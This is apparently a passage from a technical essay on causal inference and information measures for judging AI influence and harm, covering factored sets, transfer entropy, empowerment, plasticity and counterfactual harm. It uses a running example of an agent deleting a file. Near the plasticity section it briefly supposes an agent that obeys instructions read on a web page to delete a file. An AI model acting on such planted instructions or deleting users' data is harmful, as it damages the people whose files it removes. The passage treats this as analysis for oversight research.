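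For example, suppose that a switch X is at −1 or 1 equally often, and that a reading Y averages μ − λ or μ + λ accordingly, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The readings form two humps. If the switch causes the reading, the source is a fair coin and the machine just moves a bell curve left or right. If the reading causes the switch position, the machine has to follow

P(X = 1 | y) = ½ [1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)].

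This curve must be centred exactly between the humps, and its steepness must match their distance and width. If either were slightly off, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves. This tuning would itself need a causal explanation, so Janzing and Schölkopf reject the hypothesis that the reading causes the position.

Janzing and Steudel apply the same idea to cases where Y = f(X) + E and the noise E is independent of X. Usually no such equation holds in the opposite direction. They prove that if Y were the cause instead, P(X | Y) would contain nearly all the information in P(Y), which would be a strange coincidence when P(Y) is complex. But if f is linear and both X and the noise are normally distributed, such equations hold in both directions and the method can't identify the cause.

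*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) connects this to the direction of time. It postulates that if someone prepares a system without knowing the law that will govern it, the initial state and the law share no information. When particles fly towards a bumpy wall, their positions contain information about the bumps only after they bounce off. Elga's reversed egg, with its sound waves converging on the pan, similarly starts from a state that would have to be tuned to the laws.

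No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) and *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) instead compare causal directions by the length of the code needed to describe a fitted model and the data given that model. The inferred direction can then depend on which models the researcher allows.

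### Tracing an anomaly to its source

Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, use these ideas to find where something went wrong. They measure how anomalous an observation x is by its randomness deficiency,

δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P\*).

The first term is the length of x in the code best suited to the distribution P. If x has a much shorter description than this, it is special. For example, if a device that should print a thousand random bits prints a thousand zeros, every string was equally likely, so the code for each is a thousand bits long. But a few bits are enough to describe this string, so its deficiency is nearly a thousand.

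If X causes Y and the mechanisms are independent, then δ(x, y) = δ(x) + δ(y | x). An investigator can therefore divide the anomaly between the mechanism that produced x and the one that turned it into y. Ebtekar and colleagues also show that a weak anomaly can't cause a strong one if the mechanisms are independent. Someone who knows a mechanism can get around this limit by choosing an ordinary-looking input that leads to an extraordinary result.

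They call their contribution purely conceptual. For a few yes-or-no variables like those in the file example, the unknown constants could be larger than the deficiencies. Finding an anomaly is also different from finding a cause. If the agent almost never deletes such files, its command is the anomaly and the rest of the server worked normally. But if it deletes them every day, nothing is anomalous even though the agent removed the file.

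### A definition or a postulate?

Reichenbach hoped to define the direction of causation statistically. He claimed that correlated events often have an earlier event that screens them off and no later one, but rarely or never the reverse, and proposed that causes lie on the side with the screening event. In 1990, Frank Arntzenius objected that in a deterministic system, all the states in which the common cause occurs evolve into a set of states, later than both effects, that screens off the effects just as well. One reply is that this set is too miscellaneous to count as an event, but the Stanford Encyclopedia finds no principled reason in statistical mechanics why that should always be so. Weslake (2006) also argues against reducing the direction of causation to the common cause principle, partly because of correlations in quantum mechanics.

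The four conditions don't define a common cause either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, some common causes fail them and some things that meet them aren't common causes. If two events have two common causes, neither cause has to screen off the events on its own. In a chain from X through Z to Y, Z can meet all four conditions even though it doesn't cause X.

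If we instead defined the causal structure as whichever graph satisfies the Markov condition and faithfulness, there would be no fact about whether three variables form a chain (X → Z → Y) or a fork (X ← Z → Y). Yet we can distinguish them by experiment, since intervening on X changes Y in the chain but not in the fork. A reductionist could reply that an experiment just adds another variable, such as a coin flip that influences X. The coin is independent of Z in the fork, where both are causes of X, but not in the chain. This is a good reply when such a coin exists. When it doesn't, we have to ask what the data would have been like if it had, which is a counterfactual question.

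Janzing and Schölkopf present the Markov condition as a postulate that connects causal terms, such as "direct causes", with information, which seems the right way to understand it. One can derive the condition from structural equations, but only by assuming that the background influences on different variables are independent. People normally justify that assumption by saying that these influences have no common cause, which assumes Reichenbach's principle.

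Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, define a form of causation in terms of compression. Given data from several environments, such as countries, they select the program that compresses the data best. X "algorithmically causes" Y if that program contains a step "if X = …, then Y = …" and no step in the opposite direction. Compression favours steps that the program can reuse in many environments. For example, a program that stores facts about falling objects saves space by treating "on earth" as the condition and the acceleration as the result. The definition uses no causal facts, so it could count as a reduction, but of a weaker notion. Liang and colleagues say that it describes the selected program, not the distribution of the data, and that the selection depends on the kind of computer used to measure program length. Two researchers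 who chose different computers could therefore disagree about whether X algorithmically causes Y without either being mistaken.

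## Factored sets and influence without graphs

Inferring causal order from independence starts with a list of variables, and the result depends on that list. A researcher who measures the wrong quantities can end up with the wrong graph however much data she collects. Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts instead with a finite set of possible worlds and counts every property of those worlds as a variable. Many of these properties are fixed functions of one another, which causes trouble for graphs, so Garrabrant does not use them. He developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

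### Worlds as combinations of factors

A partition divides a set into non-empty, non-overlapping parts that together contain every element. Every variable partitions the set of possible worlds by grouping together the worlds in which it has the same value. The file example has four possible worlds, written 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the first digit is the agent's command (A) and the second is the scheduled job (B). A divides them into {11, 10} and {01, 00}. The loss, L, divides them into {11, 10, 01} and {00}. DA, the removal of the file by the agent's command, gives the same partition as A, so in this framework A and DA are the same variable.

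A factorization is a set of partitions, called factors, such that if we choose one part from each factor, exactly one world lies in all the chosen parts. Each factor must have more than one part. A and B form a factorization, because exactly one world has each combination of their values. A and L do not, because there is no world where the agent gives a command and the file survives. A factored set is a set of worlds together with a factorization of it.

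A set of four worlds has four factorizations. Three of them use two of the partitions A, B and "A differs from B". The fourth has a single factor that separates all the worlds. The number of factorizations grows quickly, to 1,681 for eight worlds and more than 13 million for twelve, so it matters a lot which one we use. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant suggests thinking of the factors as independent sources of randomness that determine everything else.

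### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that always determines its value. If the factors are A and B, the history of A is {A} and the history of L is {A, B}. If the agent issued its command, the file is lost whatever the value of B. Otherwise, whether it is lost depends on B, so the history of L includes both factors.

Two definitions follow:

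- X and Y are **orthogonal** if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is **before** Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history. It is strictly before Y if Y's history also contains something more.

So the command and the job are orthogonal, and each is strictly before the loss.

New information can link factors that were separate. Suppose we learn that the file is lost, which leaves the worlds 11, 10 and 01. If the agent did nothing, the job must have been scheduled. The history of X given an event is therefore the smallest set of factors that determines X within the event and has no link, given the event, to any factor outside the set. Having no link means that if we take the values of the factors in the set from one world in the event and all other values from another world in the event, the resulting world is also in the event. Given the loss, A and B both have the history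 {A, B}, so they are no longer orthogonal, which matches the collider pattern in causal graphs.

X and Y are orthogonal given Z if their histories don't overlap given any value of Z. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem connects this to probability. A distribution factorizes over a factored set if the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. The theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, for every distribution that factorizes and all values x, y and z,

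P(x, z) P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) P(z).

This equation expresses conditional independence without dividing by a probability that might be zero. Orthogonality therefore corresponds exactly to the independences that hold whatever probabilities the factors have.

The theorem requires the set to be finite. It fails, for example, for infinite strings of independent bits. Whether a string is all zeros and whether it is all ones are independent questions in every distribution that factorizes, because at least one of these outcomes must have probability zero. Yet the answer to each question depends on every bit, so the two questions have the same history.

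### Two bits

Suppose that we observe two bits, X and Y, many times. Let Z be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% (Z = 0) | 9% (Z = 1) |
| X = 1 | 81% (Z = 1) | 9% (Z = 0) |

X is 0 in 10% of all cases, but in only 1 of every 82 cases where Y is 0, so X and Y are dependent. If X and Y are the only variables on our list, we can't determine the direction of influence from independence tests.

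But X is independent of Z. The bits match in 1% + 9% = 10% of cases. If X and Z are independent, X and Z should both be 0 in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases, and they are. The other three products also agree with the table: 10% × 90% = 9%, 90% × 90% = 81% and 90% × 10% = 9%. If we treat this independence as orthogonality, we can work out an order:

1. Y and Z together determine X, so each factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of Z.
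2. X and Z are orthogonal, so none of those factors is in Z's history. They must all be in Y's.
3. X and Y together determine Z, so by the same reasoning Z's history also lies within Y's.
4. Z isn't constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's.

Therefore X is strictly before Y. The argument holds for every factored set that could model the data, including those with hidden structure, where several worlds produce the same observed outcome. It also extends to longer sequences. Suppose a third bit is correlated with X and Z. If, once we know Y, the third bit is independent of each of them but still uncertain, then Y is strictly before the third bit.

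Someone using graphs could have added Z to the list of variables and found that X and Z both point to Y. In a factored set, nobody has to think of adding Z, because it is already a property of the four outcomes.

### When an independence is a coincidence

One objection is that a program could produce the same table by choosing Y first. It sets Y to 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 1, it tosses a fair coin for X, and if Y is 0, it sets X to 1 with probability 81/82. In this program, Y influences X, not the reverse.

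The usual reply is that X and Z are independent in this program only because somebody tuned its numbers. If we change 81/82 to 80/82, the bits differ about 90% of the time when X is 1 but only 82% when X is 0, so X and Z are no longer independent. By contrast, if X and Z come from separate sources and together determine Y, they are independent whatever their probabilities.

This reply is correct but proves less than it seems to. Suppose that the program chooses X first and then chooses Y with some probability that depends on X. X and Z are then independent only if Y is equally likely to differ from X whether X is 0 or 1, which is also a coincidence. So the independence favours one kind of mechanism, in which a separate source decides whether to flip X, and not "X influences Y" over "Y influences X" in general. Inferring that X influences Y is reasonable for a noisy telephone line that flips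 zeros and ones equally often, because if the line had carried Y and produced X, Y would have been independent of Z, which it isn't. For an unfamiliar mechanism the inference is much weaker, and it rests on a version of the faithfulness assumption.

Equal probabilities cause a worse problem. Let X mean that a person is taller than the median and Y that she is older than the median, and suppose that 30% of people are both. Then 30% are neither, and 20% fall into each mixed group. X and Y differ for 40% of people in each height group and each age group, so X and Y are each independent of Z. The four steps would then show that X is strictly before Y and that Y is strictly before X, which is impossible, so no factored set can represent all of these independences as orthogonality.

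Garrabrant said on the AXRP podcast that his framework, like Pearl's, sets aside special coincidences, such as a probability of one half. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that a computer can output only countably many probabilities, so ignoring special values could rule out every probability it might assign. Garrabrant tentatively proposed adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but he did not know how inference would work with them.

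### Variables at several levels of abstraction

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in terms of random variables and shows more exactly what graphs leave out. Its example uses a list of quantities X, such as the energies of all the particles in a gas, their average Y, and W, which equals Y plus independent noise. Once we know the average, learning the individual energies adds no information about W. Once we know the individual energies, we already know the average, so learning W adds no information about it.

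No graph on these variables represents exactly these independences. Under d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences from a graph, if Y separates W from X and X separates W from Y, then W must be separated from X and Y together. But W depends on the average. A factored space with the individual energies and the noise as its factors gives the right independences. Given Y, the history of X contains only energies and the history of W contains only the noise. Given X, Y is constant, so its history is empty.

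Garrabrant and colleagues use "structural independence" for what the earlier paper called orthogonality, and they prove that it is equivalent to independence in every distribution that factorizes. They also prove the stronger result that an independence must be structural if it survives every sufficiently small change to the factors' probabilities. If we already know the factors, this makes precise the claim that the program that chose Y first was finely tuned.

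Structural and statistical independence can differ. If we toss two fair coins, whether they match is statistically independent of how the first coin lands. These two facts are not structurally independent, because both depend on the first toss. A slight bias in the second coin would make them statistically dependent as well. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias the first coin, which leaves the statistical independence intact.) Similarly, if someone encrypts a message by combining it with a random string of bits, the encrypted text may be statistically independent of the message. The message still helps determine the text, so structural dependence describes its influence better.

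### Changing a factor instead of intervening

An intervention in a structural causal model replaces an equation. In a factored set, which has no equations, we can instead change the value of one factor and keep the others, and the result is always another world in the set. Garrabrant told AXRP that a factored set can therefore be viewed as "a theory of intervention".

Garrabrant also defines a "chimera function", which builds a world by taking some factors from one world and the rest from another. He uses it to prove theorems, not to analyse counterfactuals, but it suggests a way to recover them. We start from the actual world, change the factor in question and see which world results. In the file example, the actual world is 11. Changing A gives 01, where the job removes the file, so the loss would still have happened. The but-for test gives the same result, and this method shares its problem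 with preemption.

Halpern's modified definition solved that problem by holding DB at 0, which means supposing that the scheduled job finds the file and leaves it alone. None of the four worlds matches this. We can add worlds that do by using a procedure from Garrabrant and colleagues for turning a graph into a factored space. It creates one factor for what each variable does under each combination of values of its direct causes. Our five variables need 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 12 factors, giving 4,096 worlds. The file is still lost if we change only the factor for A, but it survives if we also change the factor for what the job does when it runs and finds the file.

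This matches Halpern's verdict, but only because we built the graph into the worlds. Each of the 4,096 worlds specifies what the job would do in situations that never arose, so it already contains the answers to counterfactual questions.

Variables that are not factors raise another difficulty. Suppose that X and Z are the factors in the two-bit example, that we observe X = 1 and Y = 0, and that we ask what would have happened if Y had been 1. We can make Y equal to 1 by changing either X or Z. An interventionist who thinks that X influences Y would keep X at 1. Holding fixed everything strictly before Y doesn't give this answer, because X and Z are both strictly before Y and together determine it, so Y couldn't change. We therefore need a further rule for choosing which factor to change, and the order of histories doesn't provide one.

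### Earlier, or dependent on fewer facts?

Critics have asked whether "before" is the right word. Suppose ten sealed envelopes each contain a number, and Alice knows three of the numbers while Bob knows all ten. If the factors are the ten numbers, what Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows. This is true whether they opened the envelopes separately or Alice told Bob her three numbers. It is true even if Bob opened all ten and told Alice three of the numbers, although the influence then ran from Bob to Alice.

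Garrabrant and colleagues justify the word "before" by imagining that the factors become known one after another. Whatever the sequence, a variable is settled no later than any variable whose history includes its own. This holds for Alice and Bob, since anyone who has seen all ten numbers has seen the three. But it shows which variable depends on fewer basic facts, not which influenced the other. If we add a factor for Bob's slips of the tongue, Alice's history contains that factor and Bob's doesn't, so neither is before the other. This removes the wrong order but doesn't establish the right one.

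Garrabrant wanted the definition to handle agents that act on predictions. Such an agent predicts the consequences of an action, chooses based on the prediction, and then the consequences happen. If we treat the prediction and the consequences as one variable, arrows run from that variable to the choice and back, forming a loop. Garrabrant shows that a coarse description of something is never later than a detailed description of the same thing. The rough outcome can therefore come before the choice, and the detailed outcome after it.

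This feature is a disadvantage for judging influence. "Whether any file was lost" is before "which files were lost", but the first doesn't influence the second. In the file example with only two factors, DB and L have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other, even though the job would cause the loss by removing the file. Inclusion of histories is better understood as a necessary condition for one variable to determine another than as a definition of causal order.

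### Where the factorization comes from

Once we have a factorization, we can define history, orthogonality and "before" using only sets. Unlike structural equations, these definitions contain no hidden causal terms. Whether they reduce causal order to something non-causal therefore depends on what makes a factorization the right one.

The explanation that the right factors are the independent sources of randomness is circular if "independent" means that the sources don't influence each other and have no common cause.

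Alternatively, we can choose the factorization using probabilities alone. Every distribution fits a model with a single factor, in which all variables that aren't constant have the same history, so none of them is strictly before another. To exclude such models, we can require every statistical independence to be structural. Garrabrant said on the AXRP podcast that this works best when we can repeat a trial a huge number of times, but the owner of a single lost file can't repeat the loss.

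He also hopes it can identify natural concepts. Suppose an object has a number, 0 or 1, and independently a colour, green or blue. Call the object "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Someone who records only the number and whether the object is grue will usually find the two correlated. But together they determine the colour, which is independent of the number, so we can infer that number and colour are more basic than grueness. This is the two-bit example again, with the number as X, grueness as Y and colour as Z.

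Choosing a factorization this way requires no causal knowledge, so the resulting order reduces to probabilities and a rule against coincidences. But as a definition of causal order, it gives the wrong answer for the program whose code chooses Y first, because all the independences in that program's output fit a factored set in which X is strictly before Y.

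## Influence measured as information flow

A graph or a factored set can show that one variable may affect another, but not by how much. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a scale. Its unit is the bit, the amount we learn from one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. This is the average number of bits we learn about Y by observing X, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Unlike algorithmic mutual information, it belongs to a probability distribution and not to two particular strings. It is also symmetric, so it can't show which variable influences the other.

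### Adding the order of time

In 2000, Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure with a direction. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y),

where the bar means "given". It measures how much the past of X helps us predict the next value of Y once we have already used Y's own past. Suppose two servers switch between 0 and 1 at every step, always in time with each other. Their mutual information is 1 bit, but the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, because each server's own past is enough to predict it.

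James Massey had introduced a closely related quantity, directed information, in 1990. It adds up such terms over a whole sequence:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = I(X₁; Y₁) + I(X₁, X₂; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁).

By convention, each Xᵢ comes just before Yᵢ, so Xᵢ may help predict Yᵢ. Directed information is useful where there is feedback, for example when a sender sees what the receiver got and adjusts the next message. The mutual information of the two sequences equals the directed information from X to Y plus the directed information from Y back to later values of X. If an agent sends ten random bits and a server echoes each one, the two sequences share ten bits of information, all of which count as flowing from the agent to the server.

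### Where prediction and influence come apart

Both measures concern prediction, and a hidden common driver can make one process a good predictor of another that it doesn't affect. Suppose a dispatcher sends a stream of random bits to two servers, and each bit reaches the first server one step before it reaches the second. The first server's latest bit then perfectly predicts the second server's next bit, which the second server's own past doesn't help predict. The transfer entropy from the first server to the second is 1 bit per step, even though unplugging the first would change nothing at the second.

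If we know about the dispatcher, we can condition on its past too, and the transfer entropy falls to zero. Schreiber recommends doing this for known common influences. In recordings of a sleeping patient with apnoea, he found that more information seemed to flow from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but he conceded that both could be responding to something else.

Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, illustrate this with the exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose two agents vote at random at every step, and a server deletes a file if exactly one of them votes yes. Knowing only one agent's vote leaves the probability of deletion at one half, so the transfer entropy from each agent to the server is zero. Yet either agent could have reversed the result every time by changing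 its vote.

Conditioning on the other agent's votes raises the figure to 1 bit for each agent. These figures add up to 2 bits of influence, but the outcome contains only 1 bit, which comes from the two votes jointly, so we can't read the figures as shares.

In another of their examples, each new value of Y is the exclusive-or of the previous values of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which James and colleagues call an overestimate because X by itself gives no information about the next Y. They count information as flow only if it comes from X alone, but as a measure of influence, 1 bit seems right, since flipping X always flips the next Y. I think the zeros in the voting example are a more serious problem, which directed information shares because it is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

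### Computing the flow under interventions

No analysis of the records alone can fully fix this problem. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two systems that produce the same records. In both, two processes start with opposite bits. In one system, each process copies the other's bit at every step. In the other, each process flips its own bit regardless of the other's. Either way, one process runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other 1, 0, 1, 0. The transfer entropy is zero in both systems, though the processes influence each other only in the first.

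Ay and Polani therefore replace observed probabilities with interventional ones. Writing p(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone sets X to x, they define the information flow from X to Y as

I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))],

where the outer sum runs over x and y and the inner one over x′. The formula is that of mutual information with the intervention put in. A hidden driver no longer causes trouble, because setting the first server's bit does nothing to the second, and the flow is zero. We can also set other variables while measuring the flow. If we set one process's current bit and ask how much its next bit depends on the other process, the answer is 1 bit when they copy each other and 0 when they don't.

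This is a good repair, but it doesn't reduce causal influence to non-causal facts, because interventions presuppose causal facts. Sometimes we also need to know what would happen in situations that never arise. In another of their examples, two machines X and Y always hold the same random bit, and a third machine copies X. We can't tell from the records what the third machine would do if X and Y differed. With Y set by intervention, the flow from X to the third machine is 1 bit if that machine would still copy X, but only about 0.31 bits if it would toss a coin instead.

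Even if we assume a causal model, information flow can miss an exclusive-or, as Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences*. In the voting example, setting one agent's vote leaves the chance of deletion at one half, so the flow is zero. Setting the other agent's vote as well gives the correct 1 bit. But if the first agent copies the second, setting the second agent's vote also fixes the first agent's vote, so no variation remains and the flow drops back to zero.

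Their alternative is to cut a single arrow in the causal graph. Whatever Y used to receive from X, it now receives a random value that has the same distribution as X but is independent of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the distance, in bits, between the original joint distribution and the new one. If Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, this is

C(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [p(y | x, z) / Σ p(x′) p(y | x′, z)].

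When one agent copies the other's vote, the two always agree and the server never deletes anything. If we cut the arrow from either agent, the server deletes half the time, so each arrow has a strength of 1 bit. That seems right, since without the arrow we couldn't explain why the files always survive.

Older measures such as transfer entropy are still useful. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) uses information flow to describe a system's causal structure and transfer entropy to describe the computation that emerges in it. The paper also discusses when transfer entropy is the best available way to infer an effect. An auditor who has only logs may be in that position, and can at least use transfer entropy to decide which connections to test.

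### Empowerment

So far we have measured how much influence a process has, given how it usually behaves. We might instead want to know how much it *could* have. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a goal that would suit any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options, and they measured options using an idea from communications engineering. The capacity of a channel is the greatest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later observations:

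E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S),

where S is the sensor reading after n actions and the maximum is over all probability distributions for the sequence of actions. When every action has a predictable result, this is just the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent on a grid that can stay put or move in four directions, and can see where it ends up, has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the controls are unreliable it has less, and if they do nothing it has none.

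Klyubin and colleagues call mutual information "acausal" and capacity "causal", because capacity assumes complete control over the input. If the agent chooses freely, its actions don't depend on any hidden cause, so the probabilities in the formula must be interventional. Empowerment therefore presupposes causal facts, as Ay and Polani's flow does.

Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as factual influence and capacity as potential influence. They prefer mutual information for measuring the strength of an arrow in a causal graph, partly because capacity is sensitive to inputs that rarely or never occur. I think that sensitivity is an advantage when judging an AI system's power, because an agent with permission to delete the backups can delete them even if it has never used that permission.

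The dependence on sensors is more awkward. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, this control adds nothing to your empowerment. Likewise, an agent that can delete files but can't check whether they are gone has no empowerment over them. This makes sense if empowerment is meant to motivate the agent, but not if we want to know what the agent can do to us. The definition allows other measurements in place of the sensor, so we can use the state of the server.

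### Plasticity

Influence also runs the other way, from the world to the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions. Massey's formula needs two sequences that both start at the beginning, so they generalise it to any two stretches of time. To measure the influence of steps a to b of X on steps c to d of Y, they add up

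I(Xₐ, …, Xₘ; Yᵢ | X₁, …, Xₐ₋₁, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

for every i from the later of a and c up to d, where m is the earlier of b and i. Conditioning on the values of X before step a prevents an earlier event from posing as influence within the window. If the whole X window comes after the Y window, the sum is empty and the influence is zero.

Plasticity is then the largest value of this quantity over some set of environments, with observations as X and actions as Y. Empowerment is the largest value over some set of agents, with actions as X and observations as Y. For one agent in one environment, there is nothing to maximise, and the quantity is the actual flow in each direction.

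Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. This follows almost immediately from the set-up. An agent turns the history so far into a next action, and an environment turns it into a next observation, so the two are the same kind of object under different names. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, and Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment. A useful consequence is that no design can make an agent powerful in an environment that does not respond to its actions.

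Their second result is that plasticity and empowerment compete. By the conservation law, the flows in the two directions add up to the information that actions and observations share, given the past. That total can't exceed the information that either the actions or the observations could carry. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has nothing to learn from it. In the rooms between, the mouse can partly control the light and still learn something from it.

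The bound limits how much plasticity and empowerment an agent can have together, but an agent far below it can gain both. An agent at the bound can alternate between the two, learning in one period and acting in the next. A more powerful AI system therefore need not be less responsive to people.

Under this definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its observations add nothing that we couldn't infer from its own actions. This seems wrong to me. Suppose an agent obeys whatever it reads on a web page, and one page always tells it to delete a file while another always tells it to keep the file. The agent behaves differently on the two pages, which is surely influence, but its plasticity is zero on each. Its plasticity is also zero relative to the set containing both, because that value is just the larger of the two and involves no comparison between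 the pages. To get 1 bit, we have to add an environment that picks the instruction at random. Abel and colleagues accept the zero for deterministic environments because such an environment could not have been otherwise. They suggest using interventions to specify how an environment could differ, which again brings in causal facts.

### An equation for maximising plasticity

In September 2026, Lucas and Precup, in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, took a first step towards agents that seek plasticity. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the reward now plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Theirs is

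V(s, a) = max E[log (π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)].

Here s and a are the last state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. The maximum is over policies π, which give the probability of each action. q is the probability of a′ before anyone knows s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The logarithm is positive when seeing the new state made the agent more likely to act as it did. On average it equals the mutual information between the new state and the next action. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that a deterministic policy can achieve it.

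Lucas and Precup tried their method on three very small problems. In a world with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In another test, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where it moved freely or to one where every action sent it somewhere random, and it went to the random room. The measure rewards this because reacting to noise counts as much as reacting to evidence, which suggests that plasticity alone is a poor target for an agent meant to learn. Lucas and Precup present the work as preliminary. They also found that policies with equal value under their equation can differ in total plasticity, so the equation doesn't quite match the definition of Abel and colleagues.

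An agent that follows a fixed rule has zero *actual* empowerment, because anyone who has seen its observations can work out its actions, so the actions add no information about what comes next. This is true of an agent that reads the disk and deletes old files whenever the disk is 90% full, however many files it deletes. Its capacity can still be large, because capacity is calculated with the actions free to vary. We should use capacity to judge what an AI system could do.

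### The file example in bits

In the file example, the channel runs from the agent's command (A) to the loss at five past twelve (L). If there is always a scheduled job, the file is lost whatever the agent does, so the channel's capacity is 0 bits.

Now suppose that there is a job on half the days, independently of the agent. If the agent issues its command, the file is certainly lost. If it refrains, the file survives with probability one half. Let r be the probability that the agent refrains, so that the file survives with probability r/2. Before we know what the agent did, our uncertainty about the file is h(r/2), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). Once we know, 1 bit of uncertainty remains when the agent refrained and none when it didn't. The mutual information is therefore

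I(A; L) = h(r/2) − r.

This is greatest at r = 0.4, where it equals 0.722 − 0.4, or about 0.32 bits (exactly log₂ 1.25). The results depend on the agent's habits and on when we look:

| | Job every day | Job on half the days |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, file checked at 12:05 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Mutual information at 12:05, agent deletes half the time | 0 | 0.31 |
| Mutual information at 12:05, agent always deletes | 0 | 0 |
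| Capacity, file checked thirty seconds after noon | 1 | 1 |

The last row differs because the job has not yet run. Capacity also depends on what the agent and whoever checks the file know about the job. If both know the schedule, the capacity at 12:05 is 1 bit on days without a job and 0 on days with one, an average of 0.5.

Figures like these can help an engineer compare permissions before anything goes wrong. An agent that may delete any of ten files that nobody else touches can leave the server in 1,024 different states, which is 10 bits. If the company restores every deleted file overnight, the agent's capacity to affect the next morning's files is 0 bits. But the number of bits doesn't depend on how much the outcomes matter. Choosing among 1,024 desktop colours is also 10 bits, while deciding whether to cut a hospital's power is only 1, so impact penalties need some other way to weigh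 outcomes.

None of the figures shows who caused a particular loss. If the job runs every day, the capacity is 0 bits, yet the agent removes the file on any day it issues its command. If the job runs on half the days, the capacity is 0.32 bits both on a day when the agent removed the file and on a day when the agent refrained and the job removed it, because capacity describes the channel, which is the same on both days.

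Using the term for the actual case instead of the average, much as Lizier and Prokopenko calculate their measures for single places and moments, still does not identify which of the two deleted the file. Suppose the agent and the job are each active on half the days, independently, so the file is lost on three quarters of them. The agent's command raises the probability of loss from 0.75 to 1, so its term is log₂ (1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits. The job's term is the same. On a day when both are active, they get equal credit, although the job found nothing to remove. If the job runs every day, the agent's term is 0.

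Cutting arrows does better if the model includes which process removed the file. Suppose every server has a job and the agent issues its command on half of them. If we cut the arrow from the agent's removal (DA) to the loss, some files survive, because the job's removal (DB) stays at 0 on the servers where the agent acted. The arrow's strength is therefore 0.5 bits, even though every file was lost. Halpern's definition found the agent's contribution in a similar way, by holding DB at 0. The arrow from the job's removal also has a strength of 0.5 bits, which is fair across all the servers because each process removed half the files. But these strengths don't show which process removed a particular file. Its owner needs the values of DA and DB on her own server.

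## Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

To judge whether an AI system harmed someone, we need to consider how well off people are as well as how much influence the system had. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off.

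### The formula and its default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a number. They start with a structural causal model, a utility function U that measures how well off the person is, and a default, which is the action with which we compare the actual one. If an agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm compared with the default ā is

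h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default might have produced. The first factor is a counterfactual probability, which we calculate by abduction, action and prediction. The second is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if she would not have been. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To find the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, we average h over the possible outcomes.

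In the file example, let the owner's utility be 1 if she has the file at five past twelve and 0 if she doesn't, and let the default be leaving the file alone. The job would have removed the file anyway, so the harm is 0 even though the agent deleted it. If the owner doesn't know whether her server had a job, and four servers in five have one, the harm is 0.2, the probability that the file would have survived.

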